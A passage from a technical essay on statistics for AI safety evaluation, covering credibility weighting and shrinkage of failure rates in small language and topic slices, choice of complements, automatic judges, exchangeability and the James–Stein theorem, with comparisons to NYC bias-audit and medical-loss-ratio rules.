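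The 5% tolerance is a convention. A looser tolerance would bring the methods closer together, and one of about 24% would give Swahili general the same weight of 0.29. But nothing in the older method indicates that 24% is right, and an evaluator would need to know *a* to find it.

A weight that depends on observed failures also creates an upward bias. Suppose a slice is equally likely to produce 20 or 30 failures, the complement correctly predicts 25, and full credibility takes 100. The weight is 0.45 after 20 failures and 0.55 after 30, so high results count for more and the blend averages 25.25 rather than 25. This is the reverse of the zero-count trap, where low results got too much weight. Basing the weight on the number of failures the complement predicts removes the bias.

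A more serious criticism is that no number of events guarantees a stable rate if something affects all of them at once. Minnesota recorded 69,200 car crashes in a single year, 64 times the standard, yet its crash rate changed by more than 5% in four years out of ten. Crashes are more frequent in snowy years because snow raises the risk for every car on the road. The formula treats each crash as independent, so it greatly overstates how well one year predicts the next.

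The usual remedy is to collect data from several winters, and the equivalent for an AI system is to collect cases from several periods and versions. A developer who changes the model or its safety filter can suddenly shift the failure rate in every slice. Ten thousand cases graded before the change would still measure the old rate precisely, but they would be weaker evidence about the new one. For this reason, a record from a changing system should never get a weight of 1, however long it is. Kullowatz also warns about distributions that change over time, such as when interest rates rise or mortality improves.

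### Legal thresholds for thin cells

Regulators also have to deal with small groups, and they often use a fixed cut-off. New York City requires employers that screen candidates with automated tools to obtain a bias audit every year. The auditor calculates the share of candidates selected in each category of sex, race and ethnicity, and in combinations of them, then divides each share by the highest one to get an impact ratio.

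The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) allows an auditor to exclude a category from the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must still report the category's number of applicants, its selection rate and the reason for excluding it. In *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, Mufson, Moss and Lamm (2023) describe the cut-off as consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection.

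A percentage is an odd way to define a thin category, since sampling error depends on the number of cases. One of the notice's sample audits has 168 applicants, including four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men. They make up 2.4% of the applicants, so the auditor must calculate an impact ratio for them. Three of the four scored above the median, which ties them for the highest rate and gives a ratio of 1.00. If only two had, the ratio would have been 0.67. But with a million applicants, the auditor could leave out a category of 19,000 people.

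Under the city's second provision for sparse data, an employer whose own records are insufficient for a "statistically significant" audit may use test data or add its records to those of other employers using the same tool. But according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of questions and answers on the law, the agency has set no specific requirement for statistical significance and leaves that judgment to the auditor.

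In the six-slice example, a 2% rule would exempt both Swahili slices from comparison, although one of them has the highest observed failure rate. If the two were merged, they would have 140 cases, or 2.1% of the data, and would not be exempt. Whoever defines the slices can therefore avoid a comparison by making them smaller.

The US rule on medical loss ratios uses the number of people instead. Health insurers must spend at least 80% of premiums on care and quality improvement, or 85% for large-employer plans, and otherwise pay rebates to customers. A small insurer can miss the target by chance in a year when few of its customers fall seriously ill. The rule therefore adds percentage points to the insurer's reported ratio, adding fewer as its number of life-years (twelve months of cover for one person) increases.

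The table in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Calculating the credibility adjustment* (2011) gives an adjustment of 8.3 percentage points for 1,000 life-years, 2.6 for 10,000 and 1.2 for 50,000. The adjustment shrinks almost in proportion to the standard error. Insurers with 75,000 or more life-years get no adjustment. Regulators presume that insurers with fewer than 1,000 have met the standard, and these insurers owe no rebate.

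The adjustment is a margin for error and does not blend the insurer's ratio with anyone else's. Its size reflects a choice about who should bear the cost of chance variation. The US health department (HHS, 2010) explained that an insurer aiming for exactly 80% should have to pay a rebate less than 25% of the time. State insurance regulators had considered a 10% target, which would have roughly doubled the adjustments, but rejected it because more insurers that really were spending too little would have avoided paying rebates.

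Under the current Code of Federal Regulations, an insurer loses the adjustment if it had at least 1,000 life-years in each of three years and fell below the standard in all three. An evaluator could apply the same rule to a slice across software versions, since several poor results in a row are less likely to be bad luck than one.

Presuming that the smallest slices pass, as regulators do for the smallest insurers, would be dangerous in a safety evaluation. The Swahili medical slice, with 40 cases, would pass because nobody had tested it enough to show that it was unsafe. Regulators accepted this for insurers because a mistake means an unpaid rebate. When a mistake means harmful medical advice, it makes more sense to treat a slice as unapproved until someone has tested it enough.

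### Slices found by searching for failures

So far we have assumed that the evaluator chooses the slices before looking at the results. In practice, people often search the results for slices where the system does badly. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it distorts the failure rates they then report.

Suppose the system has the same true failure rate, 1.30%, everywhere, and an evaluator divides 6,640 cases into 166 slices of 40. The chance that a given slice has three or more failures is about 1.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 166 does is 92%. Such a slice has an observed failure rate of 7.5% or higher, nearly six times the true rate, although no slice is worse than any other.

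Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that small groups are hard to estimate and easy to discover by chance. They add that a clustering algorithm will produce groups even from a uniform population, and can make the differences between them look large. The usual significance tests are then misleading because they treat the groups as fixed in advance.

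Shrinkage can correct this if the evaluator estimates s², a and the mean from all the slices searched. In the uniform example, the estimate of a would usually be close to zero, and the worst slice's estimated rate would move most or all of the way back to 1.30%. If the slices do differ, with K at 246 and a mean of 1.72%, a slice with three failures in 40 gets a blended rate of 2.5%. If the beta-binomial model is correct, that is the average true rate of all slices with this record. This holds whether the evaluator picked the slice at random or because it looked worst, since the estimate already accounts for all the information used in the search.

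The correction fails if the evaluator first discards the slices with few failures. In the uniform example, about 16 of the 166 slices would have two or more failures, with an average observed rate of about 5.5%. Their rates would also be more alike than expected by chance, because the selection removed all the low ones. The formulas would therefore give a negative estimate of a, and blending would assign all 16 a rate of about 5.5%, more than four times the true rate.

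Searching without a fixed list of slices causes a similar problem. Someone might read the failures, notice that several involve long questions about children's medicines, and define a slice around them. That boundary is drawn to include those failures, and there is no set of 166 comparable slices from which to estimate *a*. A Bayesian model could in principle cover every boundary the person might have drawn, but few people could list them all. If the cases came from users' complaints, the problem is worse, because the sample contains too many failures wherever the boundary is drawn.

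Shrinkage can also overcorrect. A search tends to find extreme slices, where the assumed distribution of true rates matters most. In the earlier example with a few very unsafe slices among many safe ones, the linear blend gave 7.5% for a slice whose expected rate was 13.8%. An evaluator who dismissed such a slice as bad luck could miss the problem that the search was meant to find.

The most reliable check is to grade new cases from the suspect slice. If its failure rate is 7.5%, another 200 cases should contain about 15 failures, compared with two or three if the rate is 1.30%. When new cases are unavailable, the evaluator can search one random half of the data for suspect slices and estimate their rates from the other half. Bi and colleagues caution that rare groups may be missing from one half, and that groups found by a clustering algorithm are hard to apply to the other half. A slice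 with a written definition, such as dosage questions in Swahili, avoids the second problem.

Barocas and colleagues distinguish between exploratory evaluations, which look for possible disparities, and confirmatory ones, which test a stated hypothesis. They regard most well-known evaluations that report results by group as exploratory. A slice found by searching also counts as exploratory until someone tests it on data not used in the search.

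### The cost of certifying slices separately

An evaluator can avoid borrowing by testing every slice until its own record is sufficient. By the rule of three, each slice needs 3,000 graded cases with no failures to put a 95% upper bound of 0.1% on its failure rate. Six slices would need 18,000 cases. The fifty combinations of language and harm in the government institutes' joint test would need 150,000 for each model, or 5,000 hours of grading at two minutes a case.

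These figures assume no failures. With one failure, the evaluator needs about 4,700 cases for the same bound, and with two, about 6,300. Even safe slices will often have a failure. If the true rate is 0.05%, half the permitted level, the chance of 3,000 cases without a failure is only 22%. For the slice to pass nine times in ten, its true rate would have to be about 0.0035%.

Using more slices also creates more chances to pass one that exceeds the limit. Each 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so if fifty slices were all slightly above the limit, we would expect two or three to pass. Keeping the chance of any such mistake below 5% across all fifty would take about 6,900 clean cases per slice, or 345,000 in total.

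Testing the slices together requires far fewer cases but establishes less about each one. If the evaluator spread 3,000 cases evenly over six slices and saw no failures, the bound of 0.1% would apply to their average failure rate. Each slice would have only 500 cases, enough for a bound of 0.6%. One slice could fail at close to 0.6% while the other five never failed.

Blending falls between these options. If the model is right, blending gives each slice the accuracy of a direct estimate from n + K cases, so grading more cases helps most where n is small. Another 100 graded cases would reduce the typical error from 0.67 to 0.57 points in Swahili medical, but only from 0.173 to 0.171 in English general.

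K changes as failures become rarer. In the example, the typical difference between slices is about 42% of the mean. If that proportion stayed the same in a system with a mean failure rate of 0.1%, K would be about 5,700. Even a slice with 3,000 graded cases would then get a weight of only 0.34, and its estimate would depend mostly on the complement.

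## What the slice is blended with

The Swahili medical slice has 40 graded cases, so with a K of 246 its credibility weight is 0.14 and the complement gets the remaining 0.86. The calculations so far have all used the credibility-weighted mean of the six slices as the complement, but an evaluator could reasonably choose another. Since the slice's own rate is 0%, each blended estimate below is 0.86 times the complement.

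| Complement | Its rate | Swahili medical, blended |
|---|---|---|
| English medical (blended rate) | 1.54% | 1.32% |
| General mean | 1.72% | 1.48% |
| Swahili general (blended rate) | 2.38% | 2.05% |
| Swahili general (direct estimate) | 4.00% | 3.44% |

The highest estimate is 2.6 times the lowest, although all four use the same forty cases. By comparison, varying K over its whole plausible range only moved the estimate between 1.0% and 1.6%. The complement hardly matters for a large slice such as English general, where using 4.00% instead of 1.72% would raise the estimate from 1.04% to 1.17%.

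### Relevant experience

*Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25*, the professional standard on credibility procedures for American actuaries, uses the term "relevant experience" for the broader data that an actuary blends with a group's own record. Those data should resemble the group in the characteristics that affect the result, such as demographics, type of coverage, and the frequency and severity of claims. If they don't, the actuary should either adjust them until they do or leave them out. The standard leaves the selection to professional judgment.

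Swahili medical could plausibly resemble Swahili general, which shares any weaknesses the system has in Swahili, or English medical, which has similarly difficult questions. An actuary might adjust the English medical rate for language. Swahili general's blended rate is 2.3 times that of English general, and multiplying the English medical rate of 1.54% by this ratio gives a complement of 3.5%. This adjustment makes the complement more relevant but adds a lot of noise, because the ratio depends on four failures in Swahili.

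The evaluator should choose the complement, and write down the reason, before seeing the slice's results. Someone who chooses afterwards can reach almost any estimate between 1.3% and 3.4% and defend it plausibly. The same rule applies to a robotaxi company deciding which cities resemble a new one.

### The complement's own error

The complement is an estimate too, and a more relevant one often comes from less data. Let v be the variance of the slice's direct estimate, s²/n, and let M be the complement's mean squared error as an estimate of the slice's true rate. If the two errors are independent, then

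expected squared error of the blend = Z²v + (1 − Z)²M,

and the best weight is

Z = M/(M + v).

This is Bühlmann's formula with M in place of *a*. When the complement is the exactly known mean of all slices, its only error is the distance between the slice and that mean, and M equals *a*. Otherwise M also includes the complement's sampling variance. A closer or more precise complement makes M smaller, which gives the slice's own record less weight.

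The 3.44% in the table does not account for this. With the pooled variance, the direct estimate for Swahili general has a standard error of √(0.01276/100), or 1.13 percentage points, which is larger than the typical distance of a slice from the general mean (0.72 points). Even if the two Swahili slices had exactly the same true rate, the best weight for Swahili medical would be 40/140, or 0.29. The blend would then be 2.86%, which is the four failures divided by all 140 Swahili cases. If the two true rates differ, M is larger and the estimate should be even lower. An estimate of 3.44% therefore gives too much weight to the noisy Swahili general estimate, however relevant that slice is.

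### Regression complements

Instead of picking one related slice, an evaluator can predict each slice's rate from its known characteristics. Survey statisticians do this in small area estimation, which produces figures for places or groups too small for a survey to measure well on its own. Their standard model comes from Robert Fay and Roger Herriot, who published it in 1979 for estimating incomes in small places from American census data. In the notation used here, it has two parts:

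pᵢ = θᵢ + sampling error, with variance dᵢ

θᵢ = β₀ + β₁xᵢ + vᵢ, where vᵢ has variance *a*.

The first line describes the direct estimate pᵢ, whose variance dᵢ is s²/nᵢ for graded cases. In the second, xᵢ is a covariate, meaning a known characteristic of the slice such as its language, and vᵢ is the part of the slice's true rate that the covariate doesn't explain. The model can include several covariates. The resulting estimate is

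Zᵢpᵢ + (1 − Zᵢ)(β₀ + β₁xᵢ), with Zᵢ = a/(a + dᵢ).

Without covariates, this is the ordinary credibility formula. When covariates are included, *a* measures only the differences that remain after the regression, so a useful covariate lowers *a* and raises K.

In the six-slice example, x is 1 for the two Swahili slices and 0 for the other four. The estimate of *a* falls slightly, to 0.0000478, and K rises to 267. The regression estimate is 2.71% for the Swahili slices and 1.59% for the others. Swahili medical's blended estimate rises from 1.48% to 2.35%, and Swahili general's rises from 2.38% to 3.06%.

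It is hard to tell whether this is an improvement. For a given *a*, adding a covariate reduces the expected squared error only if its true effect is larger than the standard error of its estimate. That standard error is 1.16 points here, so the language covariate makes the estimates better if Swahili's true level differs from the others' by more than about 1.2 points, and otherwise makes them worse. The estimated difference between the Swahili slices and the others is 1.12 points, almost exactly at that threshold. An evaluator who uses the covariate is therefore relying mainly on outside evidence that language matters, such as the earlier finding that models' safety judgments often differ between Indic languages.

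### Nested categories

Slices often belong to larger categories, which themselves belong to the system's use as a whole. Hierarchical credibility blends at each level. Let *b* be the variance of the categories' true levels around the general mean, and *a* the variance of slices around their own category's level. Then

slice estimate = Zᵢ × own rate + (1 − Zᵢ) × category estimate

category estimate = W × category mean + (1 − W) × general mean

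W = b/(b + a/ΣZᵢ).

The category mean is the average of its slices' direct estimates, weighted by their credibility weights Zᵢ. Its error variance is a/ΣZᵢ, so a category with more slices or more data gets a larger W.

This gives a compromise between the general mean and a separate level for Swahili. The table uses K = 267 from the regression and a general mean of 1.72%.

| Typical difference between languages (√b) | W | Complement | Swahili medical, blended |
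|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.72% | 1.50% |
| 0.7 points | 0.29 | 2.01% | 1.75% |
| 1.4 points | 0.62 | 2.33% | 2.03% |
| Very large | 1 | 2.71% | 2.35% |

The evaluator now has to decide only how much languages usually differ, not whether Swahili is different. But the example has three languages, too few to estimate *b*. A benchmark that covers ten or twelve languages would give a better value if the system under test varies between languages about as much as the systems in the benchmark do.

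UK AISI's *HiBayES* is a software package and statistical framework for evaluations with this structure. In its setting, repeated attempts belong to a question, questions to a subdomain, and subdomains to a domain, and several models often take the same test. A typical model for such data adds up the effects of each level on a logarithmic scale:

ln(θ/(1 − θ)) = general level + domain effect + subdomain effect.

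The model uses the data to estimate a separate variance for the effects at each level. It works with counts of successes and failures, so it can include slices with no failures. UK AISI tried the approach on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, where models solved some tasks every time and others never. A beta-binomial model, which allows more variation than simple chance would produce, fit those results better than a binomial one.

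A strict hierarchy also requires the evaluator to choose which division comes first. The Swahili medical slice belongs to both Swahili and medicine, but a tree that divides by language first separates it from the English medical slice. A multilevel model can include both language and subject effects, but the evaluator then has to estimate another variance.

### The first benchmark studies

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of four small language models on the topics and tasks within a range of question-answering datasets. For the complement, they used a machine-learning regression on features such as the question text and the model's confidence in its answers. They repeatedly drew small samples and compared the resulting estimates with accuracy on the full datasets.

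On multiple-choice questions, the blend's mean squared error was on average 30% lower than the direct estimate's and 20% lower than the regression's. The regression was usually more accurate than the direct estimate for topics with 15 questions or fewer, but often less accurate for larger ones. The model's identity and its confidence were the features that helped most. Descriptions of the topic added little, so the complement for a given model was nearly the same for every topic.

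Blending did slightly worse than the direct estimate on one group of tasks, the text-generation part of the BIG-bench benchmark, scored by exact match with the correct answer. The mean squared error (times 1,000) was 1.0 for the direct estimate, 19.5 for the regression and 1.6 for the blend. The subgroups in BIG-bench were mostly large, so their direct estimates were already precise. If the errors of the direct estimate and the regression were independent, a single weight of 0.95 on the direct estimate would have reduced the blend's error to about 0.95. The loss therefore probably came from errors in the estimated weights. It was small in absolute terms, but it shows that blending with a poor complement can reduce accuracy when the weights are also estimates.

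Herlihy and colleagues, whose diabetes data showed how quickly subgroups shrink, used a regression on the patients' attributes. The estimate for a subgroup defined by sex, age and ethnicity could then draw on data from larger groups that shared only some of those attributes. These estimates were considerably more accurate than direct estimates, especially for the smallest subgroups. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach to data from other organisations. For example, a hospital testing a purchased system on its own patients could use results from the developer or other customers as part of its complement.

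### Two uses for an automatic judge

An evaluator with forty human-graded cases may have thousands of ungraded ones. An automatic judge, usually a language model prompted to grade responses, can score all of them cheaply but makes mistakes. Its scores can improve the estimate in two ways.

One is to correct the direct estimate. In prediction-powered inference, the evaluator checks whether the human-graded sample happened to be unusual by the judge's standards:

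corrected estimate = direct estimate + λ × (judge's average over all cases − judge's average over graded cases).

Suppose the judge flags 5% of all responses in Swahili medical but only one of the forty graded ones, or 2.5%. The sample probably contained too few risky responses. With λ at 0.2, the corrected estimate is 0% + 0.2 × (5% − 2.5%) = 0.5%. If the sample is random and the evaluator fixes λ in advance, the correction introduces no bias even when the judge is poor, because the judge's two flag rates are equal in expectation.

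The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human grades. With the best λ and many ungraded cases, the variance of the direct estimate falls from s²/n to (1 − ρ²)s²/n. At a correlation of 0.61, 40 graded cases give the precision that about 64 would give without the judge. At 0.33, they give the precision of only 45.

The judge's average score can also serve as a covariate in the complement, which is how the judge has most of its influence in a thin slice. If slices with more flagged responses generally have higher failure rates, a regression across slices can predict Swahili medical's failure rate from its average score of 5%. Suppose the prediction is 2.5%, and the correction has raised the slice's weight from 0.14 to 0.16. The blended estimate is then 0.16 × 0.5% + 0.84 × 2.5% = 2.2%, compared with 1.5% if the complement were the general mean.

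Unlike the correction, however, the complement does not protect against bias. If the judge misreads Swahili and misses half the failures in that slice, a regression fitted mainly to English slices will predict too low a failure rate for it. The human grades in the Swahili slice will offset this error only in proportion to their weight.

Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, combined both uses. They first corrected each group's direct estimate, then blended it with the group's average prediction. The weight on the corrected estimate has the usual form, ω/(ω + variance of the corrected estimate), with one ω for all groups. Like *a*, ω measures how far the predictions tend to be from the truth. They chose ω by minimising an estimate of the total squared error that accounts for the corrected estimate and its complement using some of the same predictions.

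The tests covered the average star ratings of 200 food products and the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups, with true values taken from the full data. The predictions for the reviews came from a general language model and a version trained on reviews of other products. The table shows mean squared errors multiplied by 1,000.

| Estimate | Reviews, general model | Reviews, trained model | Galaxies |
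|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Predictions alone | 41.3 | 3.9 | 7.20 |
| Corrected direct | 10.6 | 6.3 | 1.03 |
| Corrected, blended with overall mean | 9.3 | 6.3 | 0.98 |
| Corrected, blended with predictions | 8.5 | 3.3 | 0.89 |

The choice of complement mattered most when the predictions were good. With the trained model, blending with the overall mean added almost nothing to the correction, while blending with the predictions nearly halved the remaining error. When the predictions were poor, the method gave them less weight and was still more accurate than the other estimates. These results are averages over groups. For the galaxies, the final estimate was closer to the truth than the direct estimate in only 67% of groups.

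In *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) borrowed only information about the automatic judge. They studied whether language models answered election questions differently depending on what the user said about their race or party. Each of the 72 tasks compared one model's answers under two such descriptions, using 186 pairs of answers. People rated the similarity of 40 pairs in each task, and the judge rated all 186.

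For each task, Emmenegger and colleagues used the other 71 tasks to learn how the judge's scores corresponded to human ratings, and adjusted the scores accordingly. They then applied the correction with that task's own human ratings. This avoids pulling a task's estimate towards the others, so the estimate for an unusual task isn't biased. The intervals were narrower than with the unadjusted scores. Only some of the pairs had human ratings, so the human data could not show whether the estimates were also closer to the truth. When they used another model's scores in place of the human ratings, the true values were known, and the method had the lowest error.

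They also proved a limit on this kind of borrowing. Once λ is set to its best value for the task, stretching or shifting the judge's scores makes no difference, because their correlation with the human grades stays the same. Further gain is possible only if the relationship between scores and grades is curved. A judge that answers only "safe" or "unsafe" therefore cannot benefit, since a straight line fits any two points. An evaluator who wants to borrow this way should ask the judge for a graded score.

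### A leaderboard study, step by step

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines these components and measures what each contributes. It uses results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, to estimate the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task. The task types come from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions. The leaderboard already held phi-4's results on all 9,324 questions, so its true accuracy on each type was known.

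The simulated evaluator saw only a random 10% of the results, or 932 labels, about 27 for each task type. Kawano and colleagues drew 100 such samples and tried three sources of extra information, all from earlier models:

- the answers of a small model specialised in mathematics, which had a correlation of 0.31 with phi-4's results on individual questions;
- the answers of a small general-purpose model, with a correlation of 0.33;
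- the difficulty of each question, measured by the share of about 2,200 earlier models that answered it correctly, with a correlation of 0.61.

These enter the formulas in the same two places as an automatic judge would, though none of them is one. The next table shows the root mean squared error, in percentage points of accuracy, as components are added one at a time.

| Estimate | Mathematics model | General model | Question difficulty |
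|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.19 |
| Blended with a plain mean | 8.04 | 8.04 | 8.04 |
| Direct estimate corrected before blending | 7.82 | 7.97 | 7.22 |
| Task type's average used as a covariate | 7.53 | 7.14 | 6.06 |
| Categories added | 7.20 | 7.02 | 5.94 |

With question difficulty as the covariate, the error fell by 2.25 points, from 8.2 to 5.9. Blending with a plain mean contributed only 0.15 points of that, correcting the direct estimate contributed 0.82, and adding the covariate contributed 1.16. The last step, which used the taxonomy (the grouping of task types into benchmarks), contributed 0.12.

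The taxonomy helped more when the covariate was worse. The mathematics model did well on mathematics and badly on following instructions, so its averages were misleading in ways that differed by benchmark. Giving each benchmark its own level removed part of that error and was the largest single gain for that model. These contributions depend on the order of the steps. Adding the taxonomy alone to the plain blend would have reduced the error by 0.23 points.

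The two small models also show why an evaluator should test a judge on slice averages as well as single answers. The models' answers predicted phi-4's results on single questions about equally well. But as a covariate, the general model reduced the error by 0.83 points and the mathematics model by only 0.29, because the general model's strengths and weaknesses across task types were closer to phi-4's. Similarly, two judges that agree equally often with human graders may differ greatly in how well their averages rank the slices.

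The choice of λ also mattered. Kawano and colleagues estimated it from all the task types together and got about a third for the two small models. Fixing it at 1, which takes the small models' answers at face value as predictions, raised the error of the corrected direct estimates to about 10.5 points, well above that of the plain direct estimates. The paper also applies the methods to user-rated conversations and proposes a score for choosing between estimates when the truth is unknown.

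### From accuracy to rare failures

The small gain from a plain mean does not carry over directly to the six-slice example. In theory, blending multiplies the direct estimate's squared error by Z, the weight on that estimate. The plain blend reduced phi-4's squared error by about 4%, which corresponds to an average weight of roughly 0.96. Accuracy differed so much between task types that 27 labels were nearly enough to estimate each type without blending. Swahili medical has a weight of only 0.14, so it gains far more from a plain mean, if the estimated variances are right.

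A better complement would still help such a slice a great deal. If a covariate halved the typical distance between the complement and the true rate, from 0.72 points to 0.36, the blend's typical error would fall from 0.67 to about 0.35. This calculation ignores the error in estimating the covariate's effect, and that error was large in the Swahili regression. An evaluator with six slices has much less evidence for estimating the effect than the leaderboard study, which had 34 task types.

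None of these studies measured rare safety failures. Fogliato and colleagues and Kawano and colleagues measured how often models answered correctly, and the others mostly dealt with ratings, similarity scores or galaxies. Rare failures cause two difficulties that are largely absent from those data.

The first is the zero-count trap, in which a slice without failures seems to have no sampling error. Kawano and colleagues excluded a task type from the comparison when all its sampled results were the same, which removed fewer than one of the 34 task types in a typical sample. At a failure rate of 1.30%, a sample of 27 cases has a 70% chance of containing no failures, so the same rule would exclude most of the slices.

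Automatic judges are also much less useful when failures are rare. Suppose a judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses. If half of all responses are failures, its flags have a correlation of 0.85 with the true grades, and the correction removes 72% of the direct estimate's variance. At a failure rate of 1.30%, about four in five flags are false alarms. The correlation drops to 0.40 and the correction removes only 16% of the variance, so forty graded cases give the precision of about 48 without the correction. Reducing the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the correlation to 0.69, and forty cases would then give the precision of about 77. When failures are rare, reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching the last few failures.

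## What happens when slices are not exchangeable

Every complement in the previous section left some of the difference between slices unexplained, and the formulas treated that remainder as random. But an evaluator often knows something about which slices are likely to fail more. If developers trained a system mostly on English, few people would expect English general to have the highest failure rate of the six slices. Bühlmann's formula ignores this knowledge, because it uses the same K for every slice and pulls all their estimates towards the same mean.

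### What exchangeability means

The assumption behind this is exchangeability, a concept that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti developed in the 1930s. Slices are exchangeable when, before anyone sees the data, nothing known would change if someone swapped their labels. Formally, the joint distribution of their true failure rates is the same in every order:

p(θ₁, …, θᵣ) = p(θπ(1), …, θπ(r)) for every permutation π of the labels.

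De Finetti proved that the members of an infinite exchangeable sequence behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution. Bühlmann's model assumes such a distribution, so an evaluator who judges the slices exchangeable has a reason to use the model.

Exchangeability depends on what the evaluator knows about the slices before seeing the results, not on whether their true rates are equal. If an evaluator receives results for six slices labelled A to F and knows nothing else about them, the slices are exchangeable for that evaluator even if one fails ten times as often as another. *a* measures how large such differences tend to be. Two slices with the same true rate are not exchangeable if the evaluator has good reason to expect one to be worse.

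Unequal slice sizes complicate exchangeability. In a 2008 *Comment* on a paper about gene data, the statistician Carl Morris pointed out that results for schools and hospitals cannot be exchangeable when their sample sizes differ. A rate based on 40 cases is much noisier than one based on 4,000, and the sample sizes are known. The Bühlmann–Straub weights account for the difference in noise, but they still require the true rates to be exchangeable, so a slice's size must not help predict its true failure rate.

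Weaker forms of exchangeability are often easier to defend. Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, describe partial exchangeability, where data are exchangeable within groups but not between them. Their example is exam results, where students may be exchangeable within a school but not across schools. Similarly, slices might be exchangeable within a language. Slices can also be exchangeable after accounting for covariates. The regression complement relied on this by estimating a separate level for Swahili and treating the remaining differences as exchangeable.

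The 75-prompt experiment in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* had no failures in English and 35 across five other languages. If we treat all six languages as exchangeable, Bühlmann's formulas give English a weight of about 0.44 and a blended failure rate of a little over 4%, which is higher than the upper 95% bound of 4% from the English results alone. Treating English as separate and the other five as exchangeable fits both the data and what people know about how developers train these models.

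### What the theorems guarantee

Whether blending remains valid without exchangeability depends on what we want it to guarantee. Bühlmann's proof covers only the average error over the distribution that the slices' true rates come from. If the true rates for Swahili slices come from a different distribution, the proof doesn't apply to them, and the estimate of *a* describes a mixture that may fit neither group.

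A famous theorem by Willard James and Charles Stein, published in 1961, makes no assumption about where the true rates come from. Suppose r direct estimates have independent normal errors with the same known variance v. Let m be any target fixed in advance, and let S be the sum of the squared distances (pᵢ − m)². The James–Stein estimate for slice i is

m + [1 − (r − 2)v/S] × (pᵢ − m).

With at least three slices, the James–Stein estimator has a lower expected total squared error than the direct estimates, whatever the true rates are. If it shrinks toward the average of the direct estimates, r − 3 replaces r − 2 in the formula and the theorem requires at least four slices.

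The bracket acts as a credibility weight. With equal slices, Bühlmann's weight is 1 − v/(a + v), and S/(r − 1) estimates a + v when S is measured around the average, so the two methods give similar answers. The theorem works without exchangeability because S is large when the true rates are far from the target, and the estimates then hardly move. With six equally precise slices and their average as the target, the total error can fall by as much as half if the true rates are all equal, and by almost nothing if they are far apart.

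But the guarantee covers only the total squared error across slices. Suppose 99 slices have a true rate of 1% and one has a true rate of 4%, and each direct estimate has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points. Shrinking the estimates toward 1% with the James–Stein method cuts the total squared error roughly in half. The typical error falls from 0.3 points to about 0.15 for each of the 99 ordinary slices, but rises from 0.3 to 1.5 for the unusual one. The method therefore improves estimates that were already good but understates the rate in the one dangerous slice, which it puts at about 2.5% on average.

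Unequal variances weaken even the guarantee for the total. In the six-slice example, the sampling variance of Swahili medical is 100 times that of English general. Dividing each slice's error by its standard error makes the variances equal, and the theorem then holds for the rescaled errors. But a one-point error in English general then counts 100 times as much as the same error in Swahili medical. The rescaled estimator also moves both slices the same fraction of the way to the target, although English general has far more data.

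Bühlmann's weights sensibly move the estimates for small slices most, but the theorem doesn't cover these weights. Suppose Swahili general had a true rate of 6% and the other five slices each had 1.2%. Over repeated samples, the total squared error across the six slices would be roughly 11 squared percentage points with blending and 9 without it. The larger slices provide most of the data for estimating *a*, so one small slice can be very different without raising *a* enough to keep its own estimate from being blended too heavily.

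The theorem also assumes normal errors with known variances, but forty cases at a rate of 1.72% produce only 0.7 failures on average, and a count that small is far from normally distributed. In a study of hospital death rates discussed below, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) warn against "the illusion of safe shrinkage estimation". They note that Stein's result, which seems to say shrinkage never does harm, refers to "a very special situation".

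### When blending harms a slice

Neither theorem protects an individual slice, but we can work out when blending makes one worse. Let D be the distance between the slice's true rate and the complement, and treat the complement as fixed. The direct estimate has a mean squared error of v = s²/n. The blend's is

Z²v + (1 − Z)²D².

Blending does harm when this exceeds v, which means that (1 − Z)²D² > (1 − Z²)v. Since 1 − Z² = (1 − Z)(1 + Z), dividing both sides by (1 − Z)² gives

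D² > v × (1 + Z)/(1 − Z).

With Z = n/(n + K), the fraction equals (2n + K)/K. Substituting s² = aK gives v = aK/n, and the condition becomes

D > √[a(2 + K/n)].

For Swahili general, n is 100 and K is 246, so the threshold is √(0.0000518 × 4.46), or 1.5 percentage points. The complement is 1.72%, so blending makes the estimate worse if the true rate exceeds about 3.2%.

This calculation uses the pooled variance s². Outcomes vary more in a slice with a higher failure rate, so its direct estimate is less accurate and blending can improve on it more. The last column of the table accounts for this by using the variance at each true rate.

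| Slice | Graded cases | Harmful distance (points) | Harmful above, pooled variance | Harmful above, own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English general | 4,000 | 1.0 | 2.8% | 3.4% |
| English medical, Spanish general | 1,000 | 1.1 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Coding agent | 500 | 1.1 | 2.9% | 3.6% |
| Swahili general | 100 | 1.5 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| Swahili medical | 40 | 2.1 | 3.8% | 6.1% |

Small slices have the highest thresholds because their direct estimates are so poor that even a bad complement can improve on them. But when a small slice does pass its threshold, the error in its blended estimate is much larger than it would be for a large slice. At a true rate of 6%, the blended estimate would average 5.8% for English general and 3.0% for Swahili general.

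Fairall and Glinnan (2026) reach the same condition in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, a paper on combining economic studies from different places. Their result doesn't require normal errors. They conclude that pooling can be attractive on average and still increase the error for a group far from the centre.

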